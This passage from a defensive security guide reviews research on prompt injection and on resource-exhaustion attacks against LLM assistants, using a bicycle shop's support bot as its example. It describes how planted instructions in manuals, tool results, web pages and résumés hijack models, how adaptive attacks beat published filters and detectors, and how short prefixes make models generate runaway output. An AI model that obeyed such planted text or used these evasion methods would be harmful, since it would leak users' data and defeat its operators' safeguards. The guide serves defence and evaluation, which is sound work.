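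A small program then checks what changed in the simulated world, such as whether a payment went out. It calculates the share of user tasks the agent completed and the attack success rate. Both figures are needed because an agent that did nothing would have a perfect security score.

AgentDojo delivers the planted text in tool results, so the text doesn't have to be retrieved by a document search. Its rates are therefore more comparable to results from the direct test described earlier than to those from the full-chain test. For the bicycle shop, the nearest equivalent is an instruction in the delivery note of an order record.

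### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

AgentDojo uses fixed attack templates, so a defence that stops them may work only against those templates. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Ten of the defences deal with prompt injection, and the other two mainly with jailbreaks, where the user tries to get answers that the developer has forbidden.

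The researchers used automated attackers and ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants. They checked the successful attacks by hand because automatic scoring can be fooled. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
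|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model can tell trusted from untrusted | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attack examples | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attack examples | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text for attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text for attacks | 71% |
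| MELON | Runs the model twice, the second time without the user's request, and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The tenth defence, Data Sentinel, checks whether a document distracts a model from a dummy task. The attackers got past it every time.

AgentDojo's static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and a reported 2% against MetaSecAlign. Human participants found 265 attacks that beat Spotlighting and 178 that beat Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated attacker succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. That comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as a success if any one of hundreds of people succeeded.

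These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested each one the way its original paper did where they could. They also deliberately gave the attacker a lot of computing power and, for the detectors, the detector's confidence score after each attempt. An attacker who slips a sentence into a supplier's manual gets much less feedback, but he could open a customer account at the bicycle shop, upload his own files and read the answers. The shop's daily limit would slow him down, though perhaps not enough, since *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark, generates new attacks for each defence in a small number of attempts.

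None of the 12 defences works by limiting what the model can do. CaMeL, an earlier defence that does, shares five authors with the paper. That overlap does not invalidate the successful attacks, but the paper reports no similar attempt to break a design like CaMeL.

### Marking and repeating text

A team can add either of these defences in an afternoon. With marking, the application adds special delimiters to the prompt and tells the model what they mean. With repetition, it puts the customer's question both before and after the documents. Repeating a 200-token question adds $0.0004 to the cost of a call, or 5% of the shop's normal price per call.

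Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, tested marking and repetition to compare them with their own defence. They planted instructions in short passages and asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, questions about the passages. On average, five static attacks succeeded 70.5% of the time with no defence, 56.6% with marking and 29.4% with repetition. Repetition also raised the share of correct answers from 39.4% to 68.2%, since a hijacked model rarely answers the question.

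Even static results vary widely. Marking let through about 1% of attacks in one experiment and more than half in another, which used a different model and a different list of attacks. A vendor that quotes the first figure may be reporting it accurately, but from a test that has little to do with the customer's product.

Repeating the question can also disrupt tool use. On InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents with tools, repetition cut the attack success rate with the same Llama model from 96.5% to 12.0%, but the share of runs with a properly formed tool request also fell, from 98.8% to 77.8%. For the bicycle shop, that could mean failed order lookups, so the team should rerun its ordinary questions after adding the repetition.

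Passage length also affects how often attacks succeed. Phan and colleagues also wrote attacks to beat their own filter, and tried them on the other defences. Against repetition, those attacks succeeded 16.3% of the time in short passages and 39.8% in passages of about 4,000 words. The attacks weren't adapted to repetition, so these results don't contradict the much higher rates that Nasr and colleagues found.

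### Training the model

Training changes the model itself, usually by showing it many attacks, each with the correct response. A team that uses a hosted model can't normally do this, but it benefits from the provider's training when it picks a more resistant model.

A model trained on fixed attacks may learn the examples without learning the general rule. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Training lowered the success rate of fixed attacks from 13.1% to 5.0%, but an adaptive attacker's success rate fell only from 41.3% to 31.0%.

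CoER trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other. Each also trains against earlier versions of its opponent, so that the defender can still resist old attacks as it learns to resist new ones. Finally, the defender trains on examples of stronger models completing tasks safely while under attack. A program checks each example for both safety and task completion before adding it to the training set.

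In the main test of 1,187 cases, the defence reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 41.3% to 0.2%. The model also completed 80.5% of ordinary tasks with the defence, compared with 77.9% without it. When attackers had eight attempts at each case, at least one attempt succeeded against the defended model in 5.0% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues ran all these tests themselves, using an attacker built from the same base model as the defender. A different attacker succeeded much more often. On AgentLAB, an outside benchmark, adaptive attacks written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 37.4% of the time before the training and 14.1% after it. That is still a large improvement, but the success rate in production is likely to be well above 0.2%.

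In the same paper's main test, attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 0.4% against GLM-5.2, another large model, though neither had CoER's training. The attacker had practised on the small model, so it may have been weaker against these two. Even so, switching to a better model is a cheaper option for a small team, and could help the bicycle shop more than adding a defence to a weak one. Another defended model in the comparison let through only 2.4% of the adaptive attacks but completed just 7.6% of ordinary tasks, so it would be useless as a support assistant.

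### Detectors and filters

A detector is usually a small model that reads a document and labels it safe or unsafe. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained one with about half a billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. This detector reads the user's question together with the retrieved text, because a command such as "delete the old file" is normal in a software manual but suspicious in a news article.

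On 659 test records, it caught 99.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless texts. Protect AI's public detector caught 88.8% and wrongly flagged 7.0%. Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90.0% but flagged 69.0% of the harmless texts, which would make it unusable for a shop whose manuals are full of commands.

A language model generated the training and test records with the same process, and Rai didn't test adaptive attackers, so the figures describe attacks much like those the detector had already seen. In a separate test with 300 passages that contained false facts but no instructions, the detector flagged only 0.7%. It wasn't trained to detect false facts, but a false fact in a manual can give a customer the wrong disc size just as an injected instruction can.

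Even a 2.6% false-alarm rate may be too high. If the shop screened each of its five retrieved passages separately, and the errors were independent, about 12% of harmless questions would lose at least one passage (1 − 0.974⁵). The detector also takes about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for a single request.

Using a larger model as the detector doesn't necessarily help. Kang and colleagues tested PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find and remove injections. With Qwen3-32B on AgentDojo, it lowered the success rate of fixed attacks from 46.8% to 25.9% and that of adaptive attacks from 72.3% to 65.9%.

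**Checking what the model intends to do.** Kang and colleagues' own defence, IntentGuard, makes the model list the instructions it plans to follow, rather than looking for suspicious text. Software then looks for the source of each instruction. If one came from a document, IntentGuard either asks the user to confirm it or hides that part of the document and runs the model again.

The researchers gave their automated attackers full knowledge of the defence. In one test, on web browsing tasks from the Mind2Web benchmark, the attackers' success rate fell from 100% to 8.5%. On AgentDojo with the same model, it fell from 72.3% to 9.2%. Ordinary performance dropped in only one of the four settings, from 84% to 81% of tasks.

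IntentGuard depends on the model accurately listing the instructions it follows, which models don't always do. In one analysis under adaptive attack, the model followed 10.9% of the instructions without listing them. Nobody outside the team attacked IntentGuard for the paper, and the tests involved no human attackers, who did better than automated ones in Nasr and colleagues' study. IntentGuard also requires control over the start of the model's reasoning text, which hosted models often don't allow.

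**Keeping only relevant sentences.** MINE, the filter that Phan and colleagues built, ignores the question of whether a sentence is an attack. It splits the retrieved text into short spans and keeps those that fit the question and each other. It looks for the set of spans with the highest value of

score = −½ log(1 − s²) − 0.4 × v

Here s is the cosine similarity between the question and the average of the kept spans, and v measures how widely those spans are scattered. The first term rises from 0.14 at s = 0.5 to 0.51 at s = 0.8. Keeping a sentence about sending an email in a passage about brakes usually lowers s and raises v, so MINE drops it.

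With the same Llama model and short passages, MINE reduced the average success rate of static attacks from 70.5% to 0.6%. On clean passages, correct answers fell only from 92.5% to 92.2%. Attacks written to beat MINE succeeded 4.8% of the time in short passages and 23.2% in long ones, where only 65.1% of answers were correct. The paper describes only one design for these attacks, so an attacker who kept trying might do better.

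For the bicycle shop, MINE might remove a clumsy instruction but keep a planted sentence that mentions brake sets. It also depends on ordinary prose with normal punctuation, so in a parts table it could easily keep an instruction along with the row the customer needs, or remove both.

### Limiting what the model can do

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes a stricter rule. Once a model has read untrusted text, the application should make it impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The paper argues that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to provide reliable safety guarantees, so its designs limit what each agent can do.

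One way to follow the rule is to use one model to read documents and another to decide what to do. Suppose the customer asks for an email saying whether the brake set in her last order will fit her frame. A supplier's manual contains a sentence telling any AI system to send order details to an outside address.

1. Planning. The first model receives the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the customer's question, but no documents. It plans to look up her last order, find the disc size for the brake set and for the frame, compare them and email the result.
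2. Order lookup. The application runs the lookup with the account number from her login, so no model chooses whose order to open.
3. Reading. A second model, which has no tools, reads the passages from the manual and the customer's PDF. It must return two disc sizes from a fixed list, or "not found". If it obeys the planted sentence and writes an email address, the application rejects the output.
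4. Comparison. Ordinary code compares the two sizes.
5. Sending. The application puts the result into a prepared message and sends it to the address on her account.

The planted sentence reached a model, which may have followed it. But that model couldn't send anything, and the recipient's address never depended on its output.

The design doesn't have to use more tokens. The planning call takes about 1,000 tokens, and the reading call takes about 2,400 if its instructions take 200. The original assistant sent 3,000 tokens twice for the same question. However, two calls with different prompts require more code to maintain, and the shop has to write a form for every kind of fact the reading model may return.

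*Defeating prompt injections by design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence called CaMeL. One model turns the user's request into a small program, and a second model, which has no access to tools, extracts facts from untrusted text. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from, so it can block an email if the recipient's address came from a supplier's manual.

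A planted sentence might still cause the reading model to return 180 mm when the frame takes 160 mm. The customer would then get a wrong answer even though the system had followed every rule. Kang and colleagues likewise object that system-level rules offer little protection against misinformation or a phishing link in a summary. For a question about brakes, the shop should quote the line that the size came from and link to the page, so that the customer or a mechanic can check it.

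**What the customer loses.** *AutoDojo* points out that such designs don't need to recognise an attack, but do need a clear specification of what the agent is supposed to do. Some questions make that easy and others don't:

| Customer's request | With separate planning and reading |
|---|---|
| "Where is my order?" | Works as before |
| "Will this brake set fit my frame?" | Works if the shop's form includes the relevant measurements |
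| "Explain this chapter to me" | Works, but the answer is free text that a planted sentence could influence |
| "Do whatever the mechanic recommends in this PDF" | Fails, because the document has to decide the action |

The last request is legitimate. Kang and colleagues argue that the only secure way to allow it is for the user to mark the document as trusted. That helps if the customer knows the mechanic, but she can't judge whether to trust a supplier's manual that the shop copied in.

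The number of tasks lost depends on how often customers ask for things the plan can't express. A team can measure it by running 100 logged questions through both versions and counting how many each finishes correctly. If the original finishes 90 and the separated version 84, the team can look at the six lost questions and decide whether to add a form or send the customer to a person.

Fixed permissions can give the shop much of the protection without a second model. The order tool should open only the logged-in customer's orders, and the email tool should write only to the address on the account. The application must enforce both limits in its own code instead of relying on the system prompt. A planted instruction could still trigger an unwanted email, but only to the customer.

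When an action needs a choice that the shop can't fix in advance, such as sending an invoice to a new address, the application can stop and ask the customer to approve it. It should build the confirmation from the actual tool call and show the real recipient and the whole message, since a hijacked model might describe a different email from the one it would send. Approval requests also have to be rare, because customers who must confirm every order lookup will soon click without reading.

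Even an assistant with no email tool can leak data if the browser loads an image from an address that the model wrote. The simplest fix is to display no images from answers. If the shop wants product photographs, the application can insert them itself from a product number. A Content Security Policy, which tells the browser which servers it may load images from, is a backup in case the first defence has a bug. Links need a separate rule because the customer has to click them. The shop can remove every link that doesn't lead to its own pages, but it also has to make sure that none of those pages forwards visitors to an arbitrary address.

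### Developers' figures for their own models

Model developers now publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (July 2026) quoted results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Against Claude Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Muse Spark (the best model from another company), and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

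This kind of comparison is useful because every model faced the same benchmark. A tenfold difference between two models would probably matter to the bicycle shop, even if neither figure applied exactly. It is much harder to use a developer's figure as a prediction, because the rate changes so much with the setting:

| Model and setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 0% in 200 attempts, without safeguards |
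| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, extended thinking | 17.8% with one attempt, without safeguards |
| The same, with 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Opus 4.8, browser agent, thinking on | 31.5% per attempt without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| Opus 5, browser agent | 0% across 129 scenarios |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 from VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the last figure and notes that Anthropic's claim concerns its own software. A team that calls a model from its own application should find out which of the developer's safeguards it gets, since they made a more than sixtyfold difference for Opus 4.8's browser agent.

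By the formula used earlier for planted documents, zero successes in 129 scenarios is still consistent with up to 2.3% of similar scenarios being vulnerable. The result gives no bound for other kinds of scenarios, such as a shop's search over suppliers' manuals.

According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The measured rate was lower, probably because some scenarios resisted almost every attempt while others fell quickly. A particular product could therefore be easier to attack than the developer's average indicates.

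Developers also choose what to test. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. The card reported a robustness score, where higher is better, so readers can't compare it directly with Anthropic's attack success rates. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for injections typed into the chat and higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content. The bicycle shop needs the rates for tools and outside content, but a headline might give only the chat rates.

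OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a caveat, added in September, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The caveat is about the company's alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as intended, but it applies equally to injection. No benchmark included the shop's system prompt, tools and documents, so the shop's own 300 trials are better evidence about its assistant than any system card.

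### Whether cheap defences are worth adding

The strongest reason to leave out a detector is that it may lead the team to give the assistant riskier tools. A shop that sees "99% of attacks blocked" may add a refund tool that it would otherwise have withheld. If an adaptive attacker then gets past the detector, the damage is worse than with neither the detector nor the tool. Adding more detectors doesn't solve this. Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they tested, even when they combined several.

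But most attackers may not bother to adapt. Rai cites a 2026 scan by Khodayari and colleagues of 1.2 billion web addresses, which found about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages. The people who planted them probably didn't tune the text to one bicycle shop's filter. Nasr and colleagues accept this point and call detectors limited but useful, because they are easy to install and can stop unsophisticated attacks.

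An alarm can be useful even if the detector misses later attempts. If the detector flags a supplier's manual, the shop can remove it and check what else came from that supplier. To limit the harm from false alarms, the shop could screen manuals once, when staff add them, and have a person review the flagged ones. This screening wouldn't delay customers' answers. Files that customers upload would still need screening on arrival.

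PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines hardened system prompts, spotlighting and a detector called Prompt Shields. Microsoft also developed FIDES, a design meant to block injections with fixed rules about where information can flow. The article calls even a 1% attack success rate a meaningful risk.

For the bicycle shop, a sensible order is to set a fixed email recipient, block outside images and remove outside links first, then choose a resistant model, and only then add marking, repetition or a detector. The first three changes stop order details from reaching a stranger through emails, images or links. A planted sentence could still make the assistant give a customer the wrong disc size, and $0.0004 a call is a reasonable price for making that less likely.

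## Published experiments on resource exhaustion

A 20-token message can make some models write thousands of tokens. Researchers have measured how long such inputs can keep a model working and how well various limits contain the damage. Most of the server tests ran on small private setups, so the results apply better to a company that runs its own model than to the bicycle shop, which pays for one by the token.

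### Why a short input can be expensive

A model processes the whole prompt in one pass, then generates the answer one token at a time, with another pass for each token. A 4,096-token answer to a 20-token question therefore takes about 4,096 passes. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that memory use also grows, because the server stores intermediate results for every token while it generates the answer.

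A model normally ends its answer by generating an end marker. Even a short question can produce a long answer, so attackers look for inputs that delay the marker. Hidden reasoning and tool calls add to the computation, as in the earlier cost calculations.

### Sponge examples and later attacks

Research on resource exhaustion usually starts with sponge examples, inputs designed to make a neural network use far more energy and time than normal. Shumailov and colleagues described them in a 2021 paper of that name. In *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to later work on translation software, where tiny changes to a sentence could delay the end marker until the output reached its maximum length.

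Their survey separates "overthinking", where the extra text is still about the task, from "unbounded drift", where the model may repeat itself without end. For choosing a limit, it is more useful to sort the same attacks by what they prolong:

| What gets longer | Example from the survey | Limit that applies |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | LoopLLM, which leads a model into repeating itself | An output cap |
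| The hidden reasoning | Slowdown attacks that work through retrieved or searched text | An output cap that includes reasoning tokens |
| The chain of tool calls | LeechHijack, which adds the attacker's own work to an agent's task | A cap on rounds and on total tokens per question |

Researchers know least about the last group. According to the survey, an agent's final answer can look normal after a lot of wasted work, so a team has to log the tokens for every step. Many of the other attacks need access to the model's internals, which the bicycle shop's customers don't have.

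### Measuring runaway answers

Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, proposed a benchmark with two main measures:

over-generation factor = tokens generated ÷ context window

stall rate = share of runs that reach the output cap without an end marker

In one experiment, researchers trained a small attacking model to write short prefixes that lead to long answers, and ran it 1,000 times against each of four open models. Output was capped at 16,384 tokens.

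| Model | Average factor, without and with the prefix | Stall rate, without and with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.66 → 2.70 | 2.3% → 46.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.36 → 2.04 | 0.2% → 28.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.82 → 1.52 | 1.8% → 0.3% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.09 → 0.50 | 0% → 0% |

For Phi-3-mini, a factor of 2.70 means about 11,000 tokens, which took an average of 220 seconds to generate instead of 49.

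A second, simpler attack searched for prompts of three to seven tokens that look like English words. It clearly beat random words only on Phi-3-mini, where it averaged 1.39 against 0.51, and a plain request never to stop already averaged 0.96 on that model. The attack averaged 0.47 against 0.42 for random words on Llama 2 7B, and 0.49 against 0.50 on DeepSeek-Coder 7B. These results don't support the claim by Manu and colleagues that the attack beat every baseline on every model. A team that wants to test its output cap can therefore start with a plain request instead of an optimised prompt.

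None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, and all are far older than the models providers now sell. The over-generation factor also depends on the size of the context window. An 8,000-token answer scores about 2 on a model with a 4,000-token window and 0.04 on one with a 200,000-token window, although the bill may be the same. A hosted model that stops when its window is full can't score above 1. Teams should give the number of output tokens and the cap in their own reports.

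### ThinkTrap and a small server

Li and colleagues used an automated search to find 20-token inputs that lead to long replies. The search needed only the length of each reply. They tried it on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, an OpenAI reasoning model and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with replies capped at 4,096 tokens. For four of them, including Gemini and R1, a search budget of 10,000 tokens was enough to find an input whose reply reached the cap. The other four needed up to 100,000 tokens. At the prices of the time, the search cost about $0.10 for Gemini and $0.44 for the OpenAI model.

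An input found for one model often fails on another. Inputs found for a Llama-based model produced fewer than 800 tokens on other Llama models, and usually on unrelated ones too. They worked much better on models trained on the same set of DeepSeek R1 answers. Changing models may stop a particular input from working, but searching for a new one takes little compute.

The researchers tested such inputs on a server running an 8-billion-parameter model on four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, with a cap of 32,768 tokens. They sent ten attack inputs a minute, a rate that many services allow. Each took about four minutes to process. By Little's law, that keeps 40 calls in progress on average, and each call gets slower as more run at once. After the 80th input, the cards ran out of memory and many requests failed.

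Lowering the output cap helped little. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, the server performed almost as badly as with no cap, and it still slowed down a lot at 256. Only a cap of 128, too short for many useful answers, kept it stable. Li and colleagues conclude that output caps are a poor defence.

The server was probably too small. Ten answers a minute at 256 tokens each come to about 43 tokens a second. If that overloads a server, so would ten ordinary customers each asking for two paragraphs in the same minute. A company that runs its own model should first measure how many tokens a second its server can generate, then set an output cap and a request limit that keep total demand below that.

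According to the abstract, the attack can also cut throughput to 1% of normal while staying under the request limits of commercial platforms. All the stress tests ran on private or university servers, so this figure was not measured on a commercial service. Commercial services received only a limited number of queries, which didn't disrupt them.

### Chatter Attack and longer reasoning

Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, targeted the model's reasoning. They put a 20-token prefix in front of ordinary questions to make the model keep doubting its own work. One version of the search used the model's internals and the other didn't. The table shows the average output on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

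| Model | Normal output | With internals | Without internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 424 tokens | 13,346 (31.5×) | 7,847 (18.5×) |
| QwQ-32B | 991 tokens | 3,298 (3.3×) | 3,150 (3.2×) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 253 tokens | 1,980 (7.8×) | 1,183 (4.7×) |

The 31.5× figure in the paper's abstract comes from the smallest model, and the other two were much less affected. Even the version of the attack that works without access to the model's internals appears to need the model's probabilities for individual tokens, which the bicycle shop's assistant wouldn't show to a customer.

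These tests capped output, and many answers hit the cap before the model reached a result. On a harder set of maths problems, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 16.4%.

In a simulated service that received 20 requests a minute, the researchers replaced 10% of the traffic with attack inputs. Generation slowed from about 80 tokens a second to below 60, and the first token took two to three times as long to appear. In their defence tests, however, the wait for the first token rose only from 22 to 40 milliseconds, which no customer would notice.

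### When the detector becomes the expensive step

Some agents use a second language model as a guardrail. It reads the conversation, the retrieved text and the proposed tool call, reasons about the risk, and then allows or blocks the action. The agent has to wait for the verdict. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text in documents the agent would read, to try to make the guardrail reason for much longer.

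Across eight models tested as the guardrail, the reasoning grew to between 13 and 63 times its normal length in characters. The eight included the hosted models Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, six older exhaustion attacks, including a partial reproduction of ThinkTrap, lengthened the reasoning by at most 20%. A guardrail that passes a test with those older attacks may still be vulnerable.

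The largest delay was in a system where several agents pass messages to each other. One check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times as long as normal, but checks on the same kind of message took 8 times as long on average. When four agents shared one guardrail, a planted document read by one of them made the others wait about two minutes and cut the system's throughput by 23%.

Adding a reasoning guardrail therefore gives an attacker another model whose output they can lengthen. If the bicycle shop's guardrail normally writes 300 tokens of reasoning at $10 per million, each check costs $0.003 in output. At 20 times the length, it costs $0.06, more than seven times the price of the customer's normal call. A detector that only returns a score is safer in this respect because an attacker can't make it write more. Zhou and colleagues argue that such detectors are worse at handling unfamiliar attacks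 because they don't reason about the context.

A token cap on the guardrail forces another choice. If the check reaches the cap without a verdict, the application can let the action through, which gives the attacker a way past the guardrail, or block it, which lets the attacker stop legitimate work. The shop can make this choice separately for each case:

- When staff add a supplier's manual, an unfinished check should send it to a person for review. No customer is waiting for the result.
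- When a customer uploads a file, the assistant can refuse it. That affects only the customer who uploaded it.
- When the assistant wants to send an email, it should show the answer on the page and leave the email unsent.

The guardrail also needs its own timeout, and its tokens should count towards the spending limits. Otherwise the shop could enforce all its limits on the main model and still pay for an expensive guardrail. A more capable guardrail won't necessarily help, because Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models could produce even longer reasoning.

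### Which defences worked

Two of the papers tested defences on their own servers. The last column gives the average number of requests in progress, which was 2.2 in normal use and 17.4 under attack with no defence.

| Defence | Li and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Output cap | Stable only at 128 tokens | 6.2 |
| Request limit per user | The attack stayed within ten a minute | 16.4 |
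| Blocking the attacker's network address | Not tested | 7.4, or 19.3 if the attacker changes address |
| Detecting repetitive output | Delayed the collapse | 9.1 |
| Monitoring for excessive reasoning | Not tested | 6.2 |
| Fair scheduling | Kept the service running | Not tested |

The request limit hardly helped because the attack relies on a few expensive requests.

Detecting repetition worked less well for Li and colleagues, whose detector looked for repeated sequences of four tokens. The detector missed many attack outputs because they repeated the same ideas in different words. The service collapsed after several dozen attack inputs, and the detector slowed normal traffic because it had to check every answer. The two papers used different models, attacks and servers, so the results don't show which detector is better.

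Asking the model to reason briefly does not replace a cap on output length. Miao and colleagues tested two prompting methods that encourage short reasoning. On the smallest model, the first method cut the average attack output from 13,346 tokens to 7,809 and the second cut it to 5,088, which is still at least 12 times the normal length. Accuracy on the same questions fell from 70% to 25% with the first method and 35% with the second.

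**Fair scheduling.** A server that finishes requests in the order they arrive can leave short questions stuck behind long ones. If it handles one request at a time and generates 100 tokens a second, a customer who arrives just after an attacker's 32,768-token request waits about five and a half minutes. If the server instead pauses each request after 1,024 tokens and moves on to the next, the same customer waits about ten seconds.

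But if the attacker has 40 requests open and every request gets an equal turn, the customer waits nearly seven minutes. The server has to divide turns equally among users rather than requests, so that the attacker's 40 requests together get one user's share. An attacker with 40 accounts could still get around this, which is another reason to make accounts harder to create.

Li and colleagues tested scheduling with turns of 1,024 tokens on a larger server running a 70-billion-parameter model. The service stayed up during an attack by a single user, but long legitimate answers took longer, and the researchers warn that several attackers at once could still congest it. In one passage they describe the server pausing a long request and resuming it later, but in another they describe it ending the request at a limit. If the server did end requests, some of the benefit came from an ordinary output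 cap. Paused requests can also keep occupying memory, so a server with fair scheduling still needs a cap on open calls.

### Running a model and renting one

Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, link OWASP's unbounded consumption to two kinds of harm, resource exhaustion and economic denial of service. Which one matters more depends on who owns the hardware:

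| | Company that runs the model | Company that rents it by the token |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of an attack | Slow answers and full memory | A rising bill or refusals from the provider |
| Effect on other customers | They wait for the same processors | They lose service if the shared quota or budget runs out |
| Most useful limits | Output cap, cap on open calls, fair scheduling | Output cap, limits in tokens or money, budget cap |
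| Who can install fair scheduling | The company | The provider, though the company can share out its own quota |

As long as the bicycle shop's caps work, none of these attacks can make a call cost more than the maximum the shop has already calculated. An answer that reaches the 800-token cap costs $0.008 in output, compared with $0.004 for a normal one. The attacks do make it easier to reach that maximum with a short message.

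Miao and colleagues point out that the expensive input can also come from a document, in which case the attacker doesn't pay or use up an allowance. If a planted manual makes every answer about brakes run to the 800-token cap, a call with 2,000 input tokens costs $0.012, and a customer's $1 daily limit covers 83 questions instead of 125. With a reasoning model and a 25,000-token cap, the same call could cost $0.254, and the customer would be locked out after three or four questions. The usage log would show an innocent customer as the heavy user, so the shop should check which documents the expensive calls have in common before blocking anyone.

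## Failures in deployed systems and the fixes that followed

Researchers wrote nearly all the attacks in the published experiments. Outsiders have also planted instructions in real web pages, job applications and emails, and a few teams have tried to count these attacks.

### Instructions on public web pages

The largest count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched the pages for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as variants of an order to ignore earlier instructions, then reviewed the matches partly by hand.

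Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were confirmed as planted instructions. These appeared on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000. The other matches were in harmless text such as tutorials, documentation and news articles about the attack, so a filter that blocked every page with a suspicious phrase would have been wrong more than half the time.

The total of about 15,300 instructions that Rai cites also includes 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected servers. The researchers queried those services for the phrases directly, so these extra cases can't be used to calculate a rate. They do help to show what the people who plant instructions want. Some instructions count under more than one aim:

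| Aim | Planted instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Override its task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Extract a system prompt or other secrets | 13 |

Site operators had written about 81% of the Common Crawl instructions, and the most common targets were programs that copy web pages in bulk. Only 13 instructions in the whole collection were meant to extract information, but those mainly targeted customer support assistants, so the small number is little reassurance for the bicycle shop.

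Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked. They gave 100 pages containing them to 13 models, in four formats, and asked for a summary of each page. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% for HTML and 0.2% for the raw server response. Plain text lacks the HTML markup that identifies a passage as a comment or a hidden element, so the instruction looks like part of the article.

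In the raw-response runs, 25.8% ended in an error, usually because the page was too long for the model, so the 0.2% is less impressive than it looks. The bicycle shop's extractor produces plain text, the format in which models followed the instructions most often. Small models did worst on plain text, following 8.0% of the instructions. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it.

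Most of these instructions were crude and had nothing to do with summarising a page. Instructions that suit the task can succeed far more often. Search Engine Journal describes a July 2026 study in which Federico Torrielli and colleagues hid text in 100 real research papers and ran them through ChatGPT and Gemini. Hidden requests for a favourable review worked more than 98% of the time on both. A supplier who wants the assistant to recommend his brakes is in a similar position to an author who wants a good review.

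The web count is also a minimum, because a phrase search misses instructions that are disguised, newly worded or in other languages, and a website can show an instruction only to AI visitors. Many of the instructions aren't new, since 66% of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already had one then. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

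### Hidden text in résumés and emails

Job applicants have a clearer reason than most website owners to try to influence an LLM. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden text meant to influence the screening in about 1% of 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. About 83,000 of the résumés came from one product over 17 months, and the rest came from employers' application systems over six and a half years.

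The researchers built two detectors. One looks for text a person couldn't see, such as letters smaller than 4 points or nearly the same colour as the page, and asks a language model whether the hiding looks deliberate. The other gives a model a picture of the page and the extracted text, and asks which words are missing from the picture. In a manual check of a small sample, both were rarely wrong when they flagged a résumé.

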